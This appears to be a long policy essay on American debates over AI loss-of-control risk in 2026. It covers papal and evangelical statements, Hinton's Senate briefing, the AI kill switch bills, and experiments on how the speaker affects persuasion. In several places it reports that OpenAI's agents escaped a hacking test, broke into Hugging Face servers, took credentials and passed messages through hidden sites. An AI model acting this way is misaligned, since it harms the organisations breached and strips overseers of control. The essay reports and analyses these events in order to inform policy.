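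The White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the same day, is also voluntary but more relevant to loss of control. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is much closer to what OpenAI's agents did in July than anything Trump's supporters had asked him to prevent in May.

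## The Pope, evangelical pastors and other religious leaders

More than half of the signatories of the May 2026 letter to Trump were church leaders. Evangelicals had first written to him about AI a year earlier. Ten days after the 2026 letter, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical (a formal papal letter to the Church) on AI. Clergy can reach audiences that scientists and retired generals can't, and Christian warnings against human pride long predate effective altruism.

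### The evangelical letter of May 2025

The Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published *Christianity in the Age of AI*, an open letter to Trump, on 21 May 2025. They address him as "the AI President" and say that Divine Providence has put him in a position to guide the technology. According to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Rodriguez spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration, and Moore, who founded a public relations firm, served on the evangelical board of his first campaign.

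They suggested creating an advisory council, or giving an existing agency a similar job, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Members would include people of faith, ethicists and others without a commercial motive. They also hoped the government was doing everything necessary to keep "nefarious actors" from using AI against the American way of life.

The signatories wrote that America had to win the AI race and that there was "no alternative", and they did not want to slow AI down. They wanted America to win by building tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

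That states the danger as clearly as anything Mark Beall told the House a month later. The letter has the same practical problem as Beall's testimony. Companies can turn a tool into an autonomous system by letting it act for longer without supervision, and the signatories didn't say who should decide when a company had gone too far. Their council could meet for years without delaying any model. By the test for dilution, the letter keeps the claim about loss of control but omits the demand that should follow from it.

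Few people signed. Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders at the release, and the online copy, which still has a form for new signatures, lists 32. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* put the number of prominent evangelicals who signed at about a dozen. One of them, Doug Clay, heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, but his signature doesn't commit its members.

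### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. There, Leo XIII responded to the poverty of factory workers during the industrial revolution. The date fits Leo XIV's main comparison, since he thinks AI may change society at least as much as factories did.

He presented the encyclical at the Vatican ten days later. In his address, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he said that AI needed to be "disarmed", which he explained as freeing it from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". This demand is mainly about AI's owners and their purposes, because an instrument does what its owner wants.

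The address is a little over a thousand words long, and one sentence in it, about weapons, describes machines that people cannot govern. The encyclical passages quoted or summarised in *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed*, The Spokesman-Review's reprint of a New York Times article, deal with work, ownership and what makes people different from machines.

| Subject | What Leo says | Would he still object if AI always obeyed its owners? |
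|---|---|---|
| War | Autonomous weapons are "practically beyond any human reach" | Probably, because obedient weapons can also serve domination |
| Work | Leaving most people without jobs would force them into inactivity, even in a technically advanced society | Yes |
| Inequality | Algorithms trained on prejudiced data can deny people healthcare and jobs | Yes |
| Dignity | AI has no body, feels neither joy nor pain, and cannot replace a person's freedom or conscience | Yes |
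| Ownership | Everyone should share in AI's patents, data and infrastructure | Yes |

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement had also compared AI to a nuclear danger, but the statement was about extinction. Leo instead said that AI, like nuclear energy, should be under public control and serve everyone, and he told his audience not to fear it.

Leo's demands are nevertheless stronger than those of the evangelicals Moore and Rodriguez, who raised the problem of controlling advanced AI without asking for a slowdown. According to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), the encyclical calls for robust regulation and a slowdown. Leo's reasons are mostly different, such as protecting workers, but a slowdown would also give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems.

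The demand for sharing, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey welcomed, could work against control. Sharing patents and data is different from publishing a finished model, but if governments applied the principle to frontier models, nobody could recall the copies once a model turned out to be dangerous. Beall raised a similar worry in Congress about open models.

### "I sleep at night"

On 28 September 2026, Pope Leo held a press conference on his flight home from France. Reporters asked whether he worried that AI might wipe out humanity and what the United States and China should do about it. The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026) reports that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but said of the experts' concerns, "I don't think that is fake news," and thought people should take them seriously.

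He did not name Trump, who had called the idea of AI going rogue a hoax, but "fake news" is a phrase Trump often uses for claims he rejects. ABC News, which carried the Associated Press's account, presented the remark as contradicting the president.

Leo also denied that the experts were raising the alarm for "financial or some other kind of benefit". This matters more for the doomer label, because David Sacks's attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" depended on the idea that money explained the warnings. Leo gave no evidence, and a pope has no special knowledge of AI researchers' motives, but he was publicly vouching for the sincerity of people whom the president's allies had called frauds for months.

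Leo described the danger of AI in stronger terms than he had in May. He said the Vatican was looking for ways to keep AI from reaching "a point where it could destroy humanity" or shut people out of the conversation. Recent events may explain the change. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and earlier in September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The question may also explain it, because Leo was asked about extinction, whereas in May he had chosen his own subjects.

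Angelus News' *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* reports that Pope Leo was "relatively optimistic" that enough people were serious about the problem. He warned against letting competition and the race towards artificial general intelligence determine how AI develops. Asked for a remedy, he suggested that political leaders, AI companies and other organisations should meet, a much vaguer proposal than the slowdown in his encyclical.

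He also mentioned the Vatican's commission on AI. A commentary that shares the encyclical's title, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), says that Leo created the commission the day after signing the encyclical and that it brings together seven Vatican institutions. Its first task was to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City.

### Dignity, idolatry and the Tower of Babel

Christians and Jews believe that God created people in his own image, so a person's worth doesn't depend on intelligence or usefulness. This belief shaped an evangelical statement on AI that Christianity Today (2019) covered four years before the extinction statement. One of its backers was Russell Moore (not Johnnie Moore), who then led the Southern Baptists' policy arm. He said no other issues kept him awake like technology and AI.

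If worth doesn't depend on ability, a machine that outperforms everyone is still worth less than any person. It may also be wrong to let such a machine replace a judge or a carer, even if it makes fewer mistakes and always obeys. This objection would remain even if engineers completely solved the control problem. It overlaps with the argument about control because both involve responsibility. Leo said that decisions about technology must never be separated from "conscience and responsibility", and people cannot exercise much responsibility for a system they cannot correct.

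Johnnie Moore's letter claims that virtually all religions warn against a world that no longer needs work. That is an overstatement, since Genesis presents hard toil as part of Adam's punishment. Leo argues more carefully in the encyclical, calling work a normal path to maturity and personal fulfilment, which is why an income without a job would not satisfy him.

Idolatry is the worship of something other than God, often something people have made. Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, warned in January 2024 that the old temptation to become "like God without God" could lead people to misuse machines that support thinking. In an AFP interview carried by Business Report (2025), Moore agreed and objected to individuals who assume "godlike powers, to make decisions for the rest of us".

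When Josh Hawley attacked the technology industry on similar grounds in 2025, he named no living executive who held the beliefs he described. The New York Times found people in Silicon Valley who talk that way. Rayan Krishnan, who runs a company that tracks AI performance, said people there talk matter-of-factly about building "a machine God". Jeremy Nixon, who co-founded a San Francisco group house for AI researchers, compared AI to the Second Coming. Neither man speaks for a leading laboratory, but their comments show that Hawley and the clergy did not invent the idea.

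Idolatry and loss of control are mostly different problems. The idols of the Bible are powerless. Psalm 115 mocks them for having mouths that cannot speak, and the harm comes from what worship does to the worshippers. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, fear a human creation that really is powerful. An obedient chatbot that millions of people consulted as an oracle would be an idol in the biblical sense, but its owners could still switch it off. The two problems overlap in practice because people who revere a system may be slow to correct it.

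Leo uses the story of the Tower of Babel to warn Silicon Valley about trying to outdo God. In the story, people who share one language try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God stops them by confusing their speech. The builders lose control of their project, but the tower never acts against them. Leo contrasts Babel with the story of Nehemiah, who persuaded discouraged people to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem, each doing a part. The contrast is about why people build and whom they include. A company could therefore be building Babel even if it kept perfect control of its AI, and including everyone in a project would not guarantee that anyone could stop the machine it produced.

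These arguments have a political advantage because believers can accept them without forecasting when superintelligence will arrive. But they can also lead people to support remedies that would not stop a company from training a system that resists shutdown. Someone worried mainly about idolatry might be satisfied by a law that denies AI legal personhood, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration proposes, and someone worried about dignity might want human judges and carers.

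### Anthropic at the Vatican and FLI among the churches

The most visible tie at the encyclical's presentation was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a seven-minute speech. Leo thanked him for "accepting our invitation". Anthropic (2026) also says Olah was invited, and describes his appearance as part of the company's effort to widen the conversation about AI.

In an opinion article, Wagman (2026) quotes Olah as saying that AI companies face incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage* interpreted his message as saying that frontier laboratories cannot be left to develop the technology alone. According to Guzik, in *Anthropic’s Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation*, Olah ended by asking outsiders, including religious communities, scholars and governments, to look closely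 at AI and push events in a better direction.

Dustin Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic ties the company to effective altruism, so an opponent could link the Pope to the movement through Anthropic. But Leo had signed the encyclical before Olah spoke, and it denies that AI feels joy or pain. Olah told the same audience that researchers had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease". He did not go as far as saying that AI has feelings, but the difference makes it unlikely that Anthropic supplied the Pope's opinions.

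The company gained from the occasion, since few businesses get to discuss their product's dangers beside a pope. The Vatican may have gained too. Nixon thought Silicon Valley paid attention only because Leo had invited Olah.

The evangelical letter has a tie to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which hosts it with a form that also invites leaders of other faiths to sign. The letter never mentions FLI, and Fox News credits Moore and Rodriguez with leading it. FLI may have posted its copy well after the launch, since the copy is on a part of its site apparently set up for the New Orleans gathering that ratified the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hosting the letter also doesn't show that FLI wrote it. FLI's October 2025 statement makes a similar distinction between useful AI tools and superintelligence, so FLI may have helped with the letter's wording, or both may just have drawn on the same public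 debate.

Moore went on to sign the October statement and endorse the declaration, as did Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. FLI had received Open Philanthropy grants by 2020, so the pastors are indirectly linked to effective altruist money through it.

FLI also has a link to the Vatican through Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the papacy on AI and signed the October statement. His signature doesn't bind Pope Leo. Leo's concerns about labour and inequality follow from a line of Catholic teaching that began in 1891, so he did not need FLI to suggest them.

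### How Sacks and Silicon Valley replied

Sacks, who had left his White House post two months earlier, responded to the encyclical by asking what would stop governments from using AI to "censor, surveil and control citizens", as in George Orwell's *1984*, if they got sweeping power over it in the name of safety.

He had raised the same objection in March, when he called Humans First "a censorship power play." That month he also shared an essay that traced the group to effective altruists, but he made no such charge in the New York Times' account of his reply to the Pope. He could have made one, because the co-founder of a company that he and his allies often attacked had just spoken at the Vatican. But attacking the Pope's backers would have been a poor way to win over Catholics, and the charge would have been hard to believe.

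Sacks's question deserves an answer from anyone who wants AI regulation. A government that can refuse a licence could make a company change what its chatbot says about politics. The risk is much smaller if the law limits examiners to testing for dangerous abilities and resistance to shutdown, and lets companies appeal to a court. Leo's call for regulation is much broader, covering issues such as work and access to technology, which gives Sacks more to object to.

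Nixon instead questioned the Church's competence, saying that it couldn't have a position on AI "because they don't understand it" and that the encyclical read like a think tank policy paper. Leo had partly conceded the point at the presentation when he said that the Church had no technical answers. That makes him less credible on whether machines will resist correction, but it matters much less when he talks about the value of work.

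None of the critics in the New York Times' article used the effective altruist label. Trump instead attributed calls to limit AI to a "conspiracy" by his political opponents. Leo was easier to fit into that explanation than most religious leaders would have been, because he had argued with Trump in April over the American-Israeli war in Iran and had criticised the administration's treatment of migrants. A Republican official could therefore treat his warning about AI as one more disagreement. Moore and Rodriguez didn't have that problem, but they had asked Trump for much less.

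### Clergy and Washington

Trump signed the executive order a year after the evangelical letter and a week after Leo presented his encyclical. It gave the main decision about testing to the director of the National Security Agency, not to a council of clergy and ethicists. The White House Accord followed the day after the Pope's press conference, but the six technology companies had presumably begun negotiating it earlier.

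Hawley has made the religious case in Washington as forcefully as any pastor, but he began before the encyclical and adopted the loss-of-control claim only after the Hugging Face break-in.

Religious leaders also lobbied Congress over who should regulate AI. On 23 June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders on technology policy, wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers to oppose the proposed ban on state AI laws. The National Association of Evangelicals hosts the letter. The Senate removed the ban eight days later, but almost everyone else also opposed it by then, and the coalition's contribution was probably small.

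A second group of faith leaders wrote a letter on 24 November, when Congress and the White House were again considering whether to override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) hosts the letter and receives money from Coefficient Giving, so this letter has a clearer tie to effective altruist donors than the evangelical one. Many rabbis signed it, along with the Latter-day Saint scholar Valerie Hudson, an editor at the Baptist ministry 9Marks and an official of the conservative group Liberty Counsel Action. Trump ordered his legal challenge to state AI laws in December.

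## Hinton's Senate briefing in September 2026

On 16 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton went to the Capitol to explain experts' fears about AI to members of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who wants to ban superintelligence, had invited him to a private, hour-long briefing with the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Twelve days later, the Pope told reporters that the experts' fears were not "fake news".

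Congress was already worried about AI when Hinton briefed senators in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July, an Anthropic researcher had resigned the week before the briefing with a warning about extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. Separating the famous scientist's influence from the effect of these events therefore takes some care.

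### A mixed panel

Hinton still had no personal tie to effective altruism and no employer to please. This time a senator, rather than an advocacy group, had invited him.

Tegmark also became known outside the movement, as a physicist at MIT. But he has an organisational tie to it through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he leads.

Cotra has the closest tie, because she used to work for Open Philanthropy itself. Axios introduced her only as one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. She was independent in the sense that she didn't work for OpenAI, but anyone looking for a link between the panel and effective altruist money would have quickly found her old job.

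Cotra's background doesn't make her findings about the break-in wrong. She had studied it more closely than the other two speakers and was probably the best person to ask about what the agents had done, though Hinton was the hardest of the three to dismiss as a doomer.

Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the list of speakers. This spared Hinton the problem he had in 2023, when he signed the extinction statement alongside the executives whose products it warned about, but it also meant that nobody was there to give OpenAI's side.

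### "Maybe a year"

HuffPost Greece points out that this was a briefing, not a hearing, so nobody testified under oath or kept a transcript. Most of what is public comes from remarks to reporters afterwards.

Hinton's best-known remark was his answer to a question about how long lawmakers had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he said, according to an NBC News report quoted by NDTV Profit. Some outlets misreported it. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* combined the answer with a separate remark, which made Hinton seem to predict superintelligence within about a year. He actually said that estimates for superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expected it in "only a few years".

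The year is therefore Hinton's guess at how long Congress has to prepare. It would make sense if superintelligence were three years away and a law took two years to write and enforce. But nobody knows how far away superintelligence is, and Hinton's published remarks don't explain how he arrived at one year, so the figure is best read as an expert's sense of urgency.

To explain the urgency, Hinton told reporters, "AI has now reached the point where AI is designing better AI." He called this recursive self-improvement. The worry is that each system helps to build a more capable successor, which then builds the next one faster, until people can't keep up. Mark Beall had told the House in 2025 that the danger would start at this point. But Hinton's sentence could describe either a system that writes code for its successor while engineers check the work, or one that does the whole job alone.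 His remark doesn't show that any company has built the second kind.

Hinton also called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl". According to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, the agents had reached dozens of servers and taken data and credentials. This was serious for Hugging Face but hardly comparable to a nuclear disaster, so "little" is an important qualifier. The comparison works better in another way, which Hinton may or may not have had in mind, because the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking abilities.

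Hinton warned directly of loss of control, and his remedy, "We need to slow down," follows from that warning. The May letter from Trump's supporters had asked for strict testing without mentioning loss of control.

Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that Tegmark asked for something more specific, an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that decides whether drugs are safe enough to sell. Drug companies also need the FDA's permission to begin trials on people. An AI agency with equivalent powers could set conditions on experiments like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped. That would fill a gap in Hawley's testing bill, which does not stop companies from running untested models internally.

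### Who came

Sanders had billed the briefing as bipartisan, and the only Republican senator there was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the NBC report that HuffPost Greece cites. Members of the House also attended. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told reporters afterward that these were the last minutes in which to gain real control over AI agents that were starting to reproduce.

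HuffPost Greece also describes an objection by Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, which seems to contradict the claim about attendance, but Paul objected on the Senate floor. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass his own AI Emergency Button Act that Wednesday and that Paul blocked it. HuffPost Greece mistakenly says Hinton asked the Senate to pass the bill, but only a senator can make that request. So there is no good evidence that Hinton himself proposed a shutdown mechanism, although several of the lawmakers around him did.

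Only one of the more than fifty Republican senators attended, a poor turnout for a Nobel laureate with an urgent message. Hinton may not be to blame. His host, Sanders, was one of the most left-wing members of the Senate and was already promoting a pause in AI development, so Republicans could have stayed away to avoid him or to avoid endorsing his bill. A briefing with a Republican co-host would have been a fairer test of Hinton's appeal.

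### What had alarmed Congress

The break-in led to the first bills. OpenAI disclosed it on Tuesday 21 July, and by Thursday Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) records that Lieu tied the bill to the incident and said it was "imperative" for AI systems to have a kill switch. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models.

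Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September brought many more people into the debate. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that improve themselves. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030 or so. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

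Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session the day after Coxon's post. Sanders announced his briefing with Hinton that same day, and his letter inviting senators referred to the post, so an insider's warning helped bring Hinton to the Capitol.

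Coxon had much less prestige than Hinton, but he had just worked inside two of the companies he was criticising, and he had given up his shares in Anthropic to do it, which makes it difficult to accuse him of warning people for money. His timing also helped, because the break-in had happened only two months earlier and was still making news. According to Stan, six research groups said in the week Coxon resigned that the agents had used at least 10 other undisclosed sites to pass messages. A resignation letter about extinction would probably have had less effect without a real incident for lawmakers to connect it with.

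Hinton did not convince everyone. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker discounted the argument because it sounded extreme, which is close to the effect the doomer label is meant to have, but still supported a special committee on AI, partly to avoid making staff learn the subject.

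Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay calling for slower development on 12 September. The Straits Times reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed. The essay's effect on lawmakers is less clear. Two days later Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that warning bells were "ringing louder than they ever have", and demanded a classified briefing on AI testing, China's access to chips and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Amodei's essay may have been one of the warnings he meant, but most of the topics he listed were familiar threats from people rather than from AI itself.

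Hinton spoke after all of this. The day before the briefing, Sanders had already told NPR that Congress was awake to the danger (Fadel, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders says Congress has gotten a 'wake-up call'*). Lieu's comments in the coverage of the briefing were about the break-in, which he called a crazy science fiction story that had really happened.

Kennedy is the most likely exception. After the briefing he said that AI might stop being a tool and turn itself into an independent species through recursive self-improvement, the process Hinton had just described to reporters. Later that day, a few hours after the briefing according to HuffPost Greece, he asked the Senate to pass his bill. Hinton may have affected how Kennedy explained the danger, or made him more determined. But Kennedy already had a bill, and Coxon had gotten people all over Washington talking about self-improving systems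 the week before.

The dates are consistent with the event prompting the first bills, Coxon spreading the alarm, and Hinton speaking mostly to people who were already alarmed. But they don't rule out a slower influence. Hinton, one of the technology's inventors, had been warning about extinction since 2023, which surely made Coxon's similar claim easier to believe.

Sanders used Hinton in this way in a Senate speech on 2 December. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he said, in the version quoted by Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades, and then Yoshua Bengio's warning that "we're playing with fire". He also quoted Amodei and Musk, and listed recent cyberattacks. He evidently thought his colleagues needed to hear from both scientists and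 insiders, and about recent events.

### Why Trump and Johnson refused

President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had rejected new rules before Hinton arrived. Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted Congress to meet the heads of the AI companies instead. He said lawmakers should not panic, and should handle AI as they had earlier technologies.

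Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Neither man relied on the effective altruist label in these remarks. They objected that regulation was unnecessary or would help China, and choosing a speaker without ties to effective altruism does not answer that objection.

Johnson has a point about haste, because a badly written emergency law could burden ordinary software without making frontier models safer. His point about China is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, which would let companies keep building powerful models as long as they could stop them. Amodei, Altman and Musk run three of the companies that are expected to win the race for America, and all three had just supported a slower pace. They may also have commercial reasons for wanting everyone else to slow down, but if Johnson met them, he would almost certainly hear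 the argument he had rejected.

A more practical problem with Trump's answer is that no president, however clever, can act against an escaped AI system unless he knows about it and has the legal power to intervene. The Kill Switch Act would give Trump's own administration that power.

### The shutdown and testing bills

The two shutdown bills differ over who decides when to shut a system down. Lieu and Moran's bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Department could order a company to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The maximum fine would be $20 million a day, according to another article republished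 by Lieu's office. Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it.

Kennedy's version may appeal more to Republicans who distrust federal agencies, but the break-in is an argument against it. IAPP quotes Josh Hawley calling OpenAI "reckless" for reportedly failing to contain the problem once it knew. If he is right, OpenAI needed someone else to make it act. Officials could do that only if they learned of an incident in time, so Lieu and Moran's approach would work best alongside a duty to report incidents quickly. Neither version would work against a system that could evade its switch.

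Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects, and Paul objected. He thought the requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. In The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, Kennedy admits that the bill was imperfect but complains that his colleagues would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts". Since a single objection was enough to block the bill, the defeat doesn't show how many senators opposed the idea.

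A narrower bill had more powerful backers. Ted Cruz was working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader. In a post quoted by Semafor, Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", a description that leaves out loss of control. The senators had started work on the bill before Hinton's visit and had not yet published a text.

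| Proposal | Main backers | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Still in committee in September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Paul blocked it on 16 September |
| Independent security audits | Six House members from both parties | Proposed in July |
| Rules on catastrophic risks | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Unpublished draft in September |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |

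Apparently, none of these proposals had become law by 4 December. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that Sanders was still complaining on 2 December that Congress had let the technology advance without basic oversight. The companies had gone somewhat further on their own. Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model while it strengthened its safety measures. UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency* reports that he, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had again said that week that the industry needed to slow down.

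Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors have to start again. By Hinton's estimate, the new Congress will then have about eight months left to act.

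## What experiments show about messengers and hidden sponsors

Researchers can test whether the messenger matters by showing people the same message under different speakers' names and comparing their responses, though no one can observe what Congress would have done in September 2026 without Geoffrey Hinton's briefing. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate change, a subject on which American scientists have long had trouble persuading Republicans.

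### Why an unexpected speaker can persuade

Suppose a listener thinks some danger has a 10% chance of being real. Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 would be real.

If 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, a professional advocate who warns about 95% of the real ones and 90% of the unreal ones gives 95 justified warnings and 810 false alarms. About 10.5% of the advocate's warnings are then right. A warning should barely change the listener's mind, however sincere the advocate is, because the advocate would probably have given it even if the danger were unreal.

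A retired general is harder to alarm. She warns about 80% of the 100 real dangers and 20% of the 900 unreal ones, which makes 80 justified warnings and 180 false alarms. About 31% of her warnings are right, so hearing one should roughly triple the listener's estimate that the danger is real, which started at 10%.

Both results come from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the listener's starting estimate, *r* is the chance that the speaker warns when the danger is real, and *f* is the chance that the speaker warns when it isn't, then:

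new estimate = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The effect of a warning depends on how many times larger *r* is than *f*, and surprise alone doesn't guarantee a large ratio. Suppose a film star warns of 5% of real dangers and 4% of unreal ones. A warning from him is much more surprising than one from the general, but it raises the estimate only to about 12%, because he is almost as likely to warn of an unreal danger as a real one. By this reasoning, Prince Harry's signature on the October 2025 statement should have moved people less than Yoshua Bengio's, even though it was more surprising.

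These numbers are invented, and listeners can disagree about the real ones. Someone who calls a speaker a doomer in effect claims that *f* is high, meaning that the speaker would predict disaster whatever the facts. Someone who thinks generals see threats everywhere could say the same about the general.

### Ten names on one letter

If ten such generals reached the same conclusion separately, the listener should be almost certain. Each warning multiplies the odds by four, so ten of them turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of more than 100,000 to 1.

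Ten generals' signatures on an open letter are much weaker evidence if one organiser recruited them all. The generals may all have relied on the organiser's briefing, and would then all be right or all be wrong. If the other nine would sign whenever the first did, their signatures add no evidence, and the estimate stays at 31%.

The organiser also chooses whom to ask, and readers see only the people who agreed. An organiser who keeps asking until ten generals sign will need to approach about 13 if the danger is real and about 50 if it isn't, but the letter looks the same in both cases. An organiser with enough patience and enough generals to ask could always produce it, so readers would learn nothing about the danger from it. They would learn a lot from the number of refusals, which open letters don't include.

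Real signatories are rarely this dependent on an organiser. Hinton, for example, was warning about AI before he signed the 2023 extinction statement. A long list of names can also show politicians that a cause is popular, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much who recruited the signatories.

### What a hidden tie does to the estimate

Suppose the listener raises the estimate to 31% and then learns that an advocacy group recruited the general. How far the estimate should fall depends on what the group did.

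| What the listener concludes | Warns if real | Warns if not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group only arranged her travel | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31% |
| She is as likely as not to behave like the advocate | 0.875 | 0.55 | 15% |
| She would warn as readily as the advocate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% |

The listener's estimate of the danger does not drop below the original 10%, because learning that a witness is biased is a reason to ignore the witness but isn't evidence that the danger is unreal. The estimate should fall further only if the listener thinks people are more likely to hide ties when they have invented a danger, or realises that the original 10% rested partly on the same group's earlier claims. So the critics who traced Humans First to the Center for AI Safety gave conservatives a reason to discount the group's warnings, but not to think AI was safe.

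A group may also recruit a speaker because she already agrees with it. In that case the tie hasn't changed her beliefs, but the listener again can't see the refusals and doesn't know how many generals the group considered before it found her.

### Republican and military speakers on climate change

In experiments described in The Monkey Cage (2018), the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested whether people respond to speakers in roughly this way. The larger experiment had 1,338 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician denied or challenged the scientific consensus on climate change. Some then read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The three corrections cited the same UN reports and shared a sentence about deferring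 to the experts, so they differed mainly in the speaker.

Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the science when a Republican politician corrected the article. The speaker made the most difference to whether they thought climate change was serious. On that question, a Republican had up to 15 percent more effect than a scientist, though the average gap was smaller. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so a typical group had fewer than 70 of them.

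A pilot study with 970 people gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Republicans who read only the denial rated their belief that the climate was changing at 6.4 out of 10 on average. The average was 7.2 among those who also read the scientists' correction and 7.6 among those who also read the Republicans' correction. But the pilot used different wording for each speaker, which may explain some of the difference.

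Benegal and Scruggs suggest that a Republican who accepts climate science is persuasive because the position is rare and can be politically damaging. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary in 2010 after he called for action on climate change. A politician who could lose his seat by giving a warning is unlikely to give it unless he believes it.

Party loyalty could produce the same result without anyone weighing the evidence. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) cites an experiment in which Republicans were more likely to support a climate proposal when Republican leaders endorsed it, partly because they then believed that other Republicans supported it too. Hinton can offer a Republican senator evidence, but he can't show that the party will tolerate a vote for regulation, whereas Josh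 Hawley or Steve Bannon might be able to.

Bolsen and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 1,850 people on Mechanical Turk in July 2018. Each person read a short appeal for action on climate change that stressed either national security or the environment. The appeal named military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or climate scientists as its source, or mentioned only "some groups". The table shows some of the larger differences between Republicans who read an appeal from a named source and Republicans who read the same appeal from "some groups".

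| Speaker | Subject of the appeal | Change among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Military leaders | National security | Belief that climate change threatens security rose 0.47 points out of 5 |
| Republican leaders | Environment | Belief that it threatens the environment rose 0.50 points out of 5 |
| Republican leaders | National security | Belief that politics drives climate research fell 0.96 points out of 7 |
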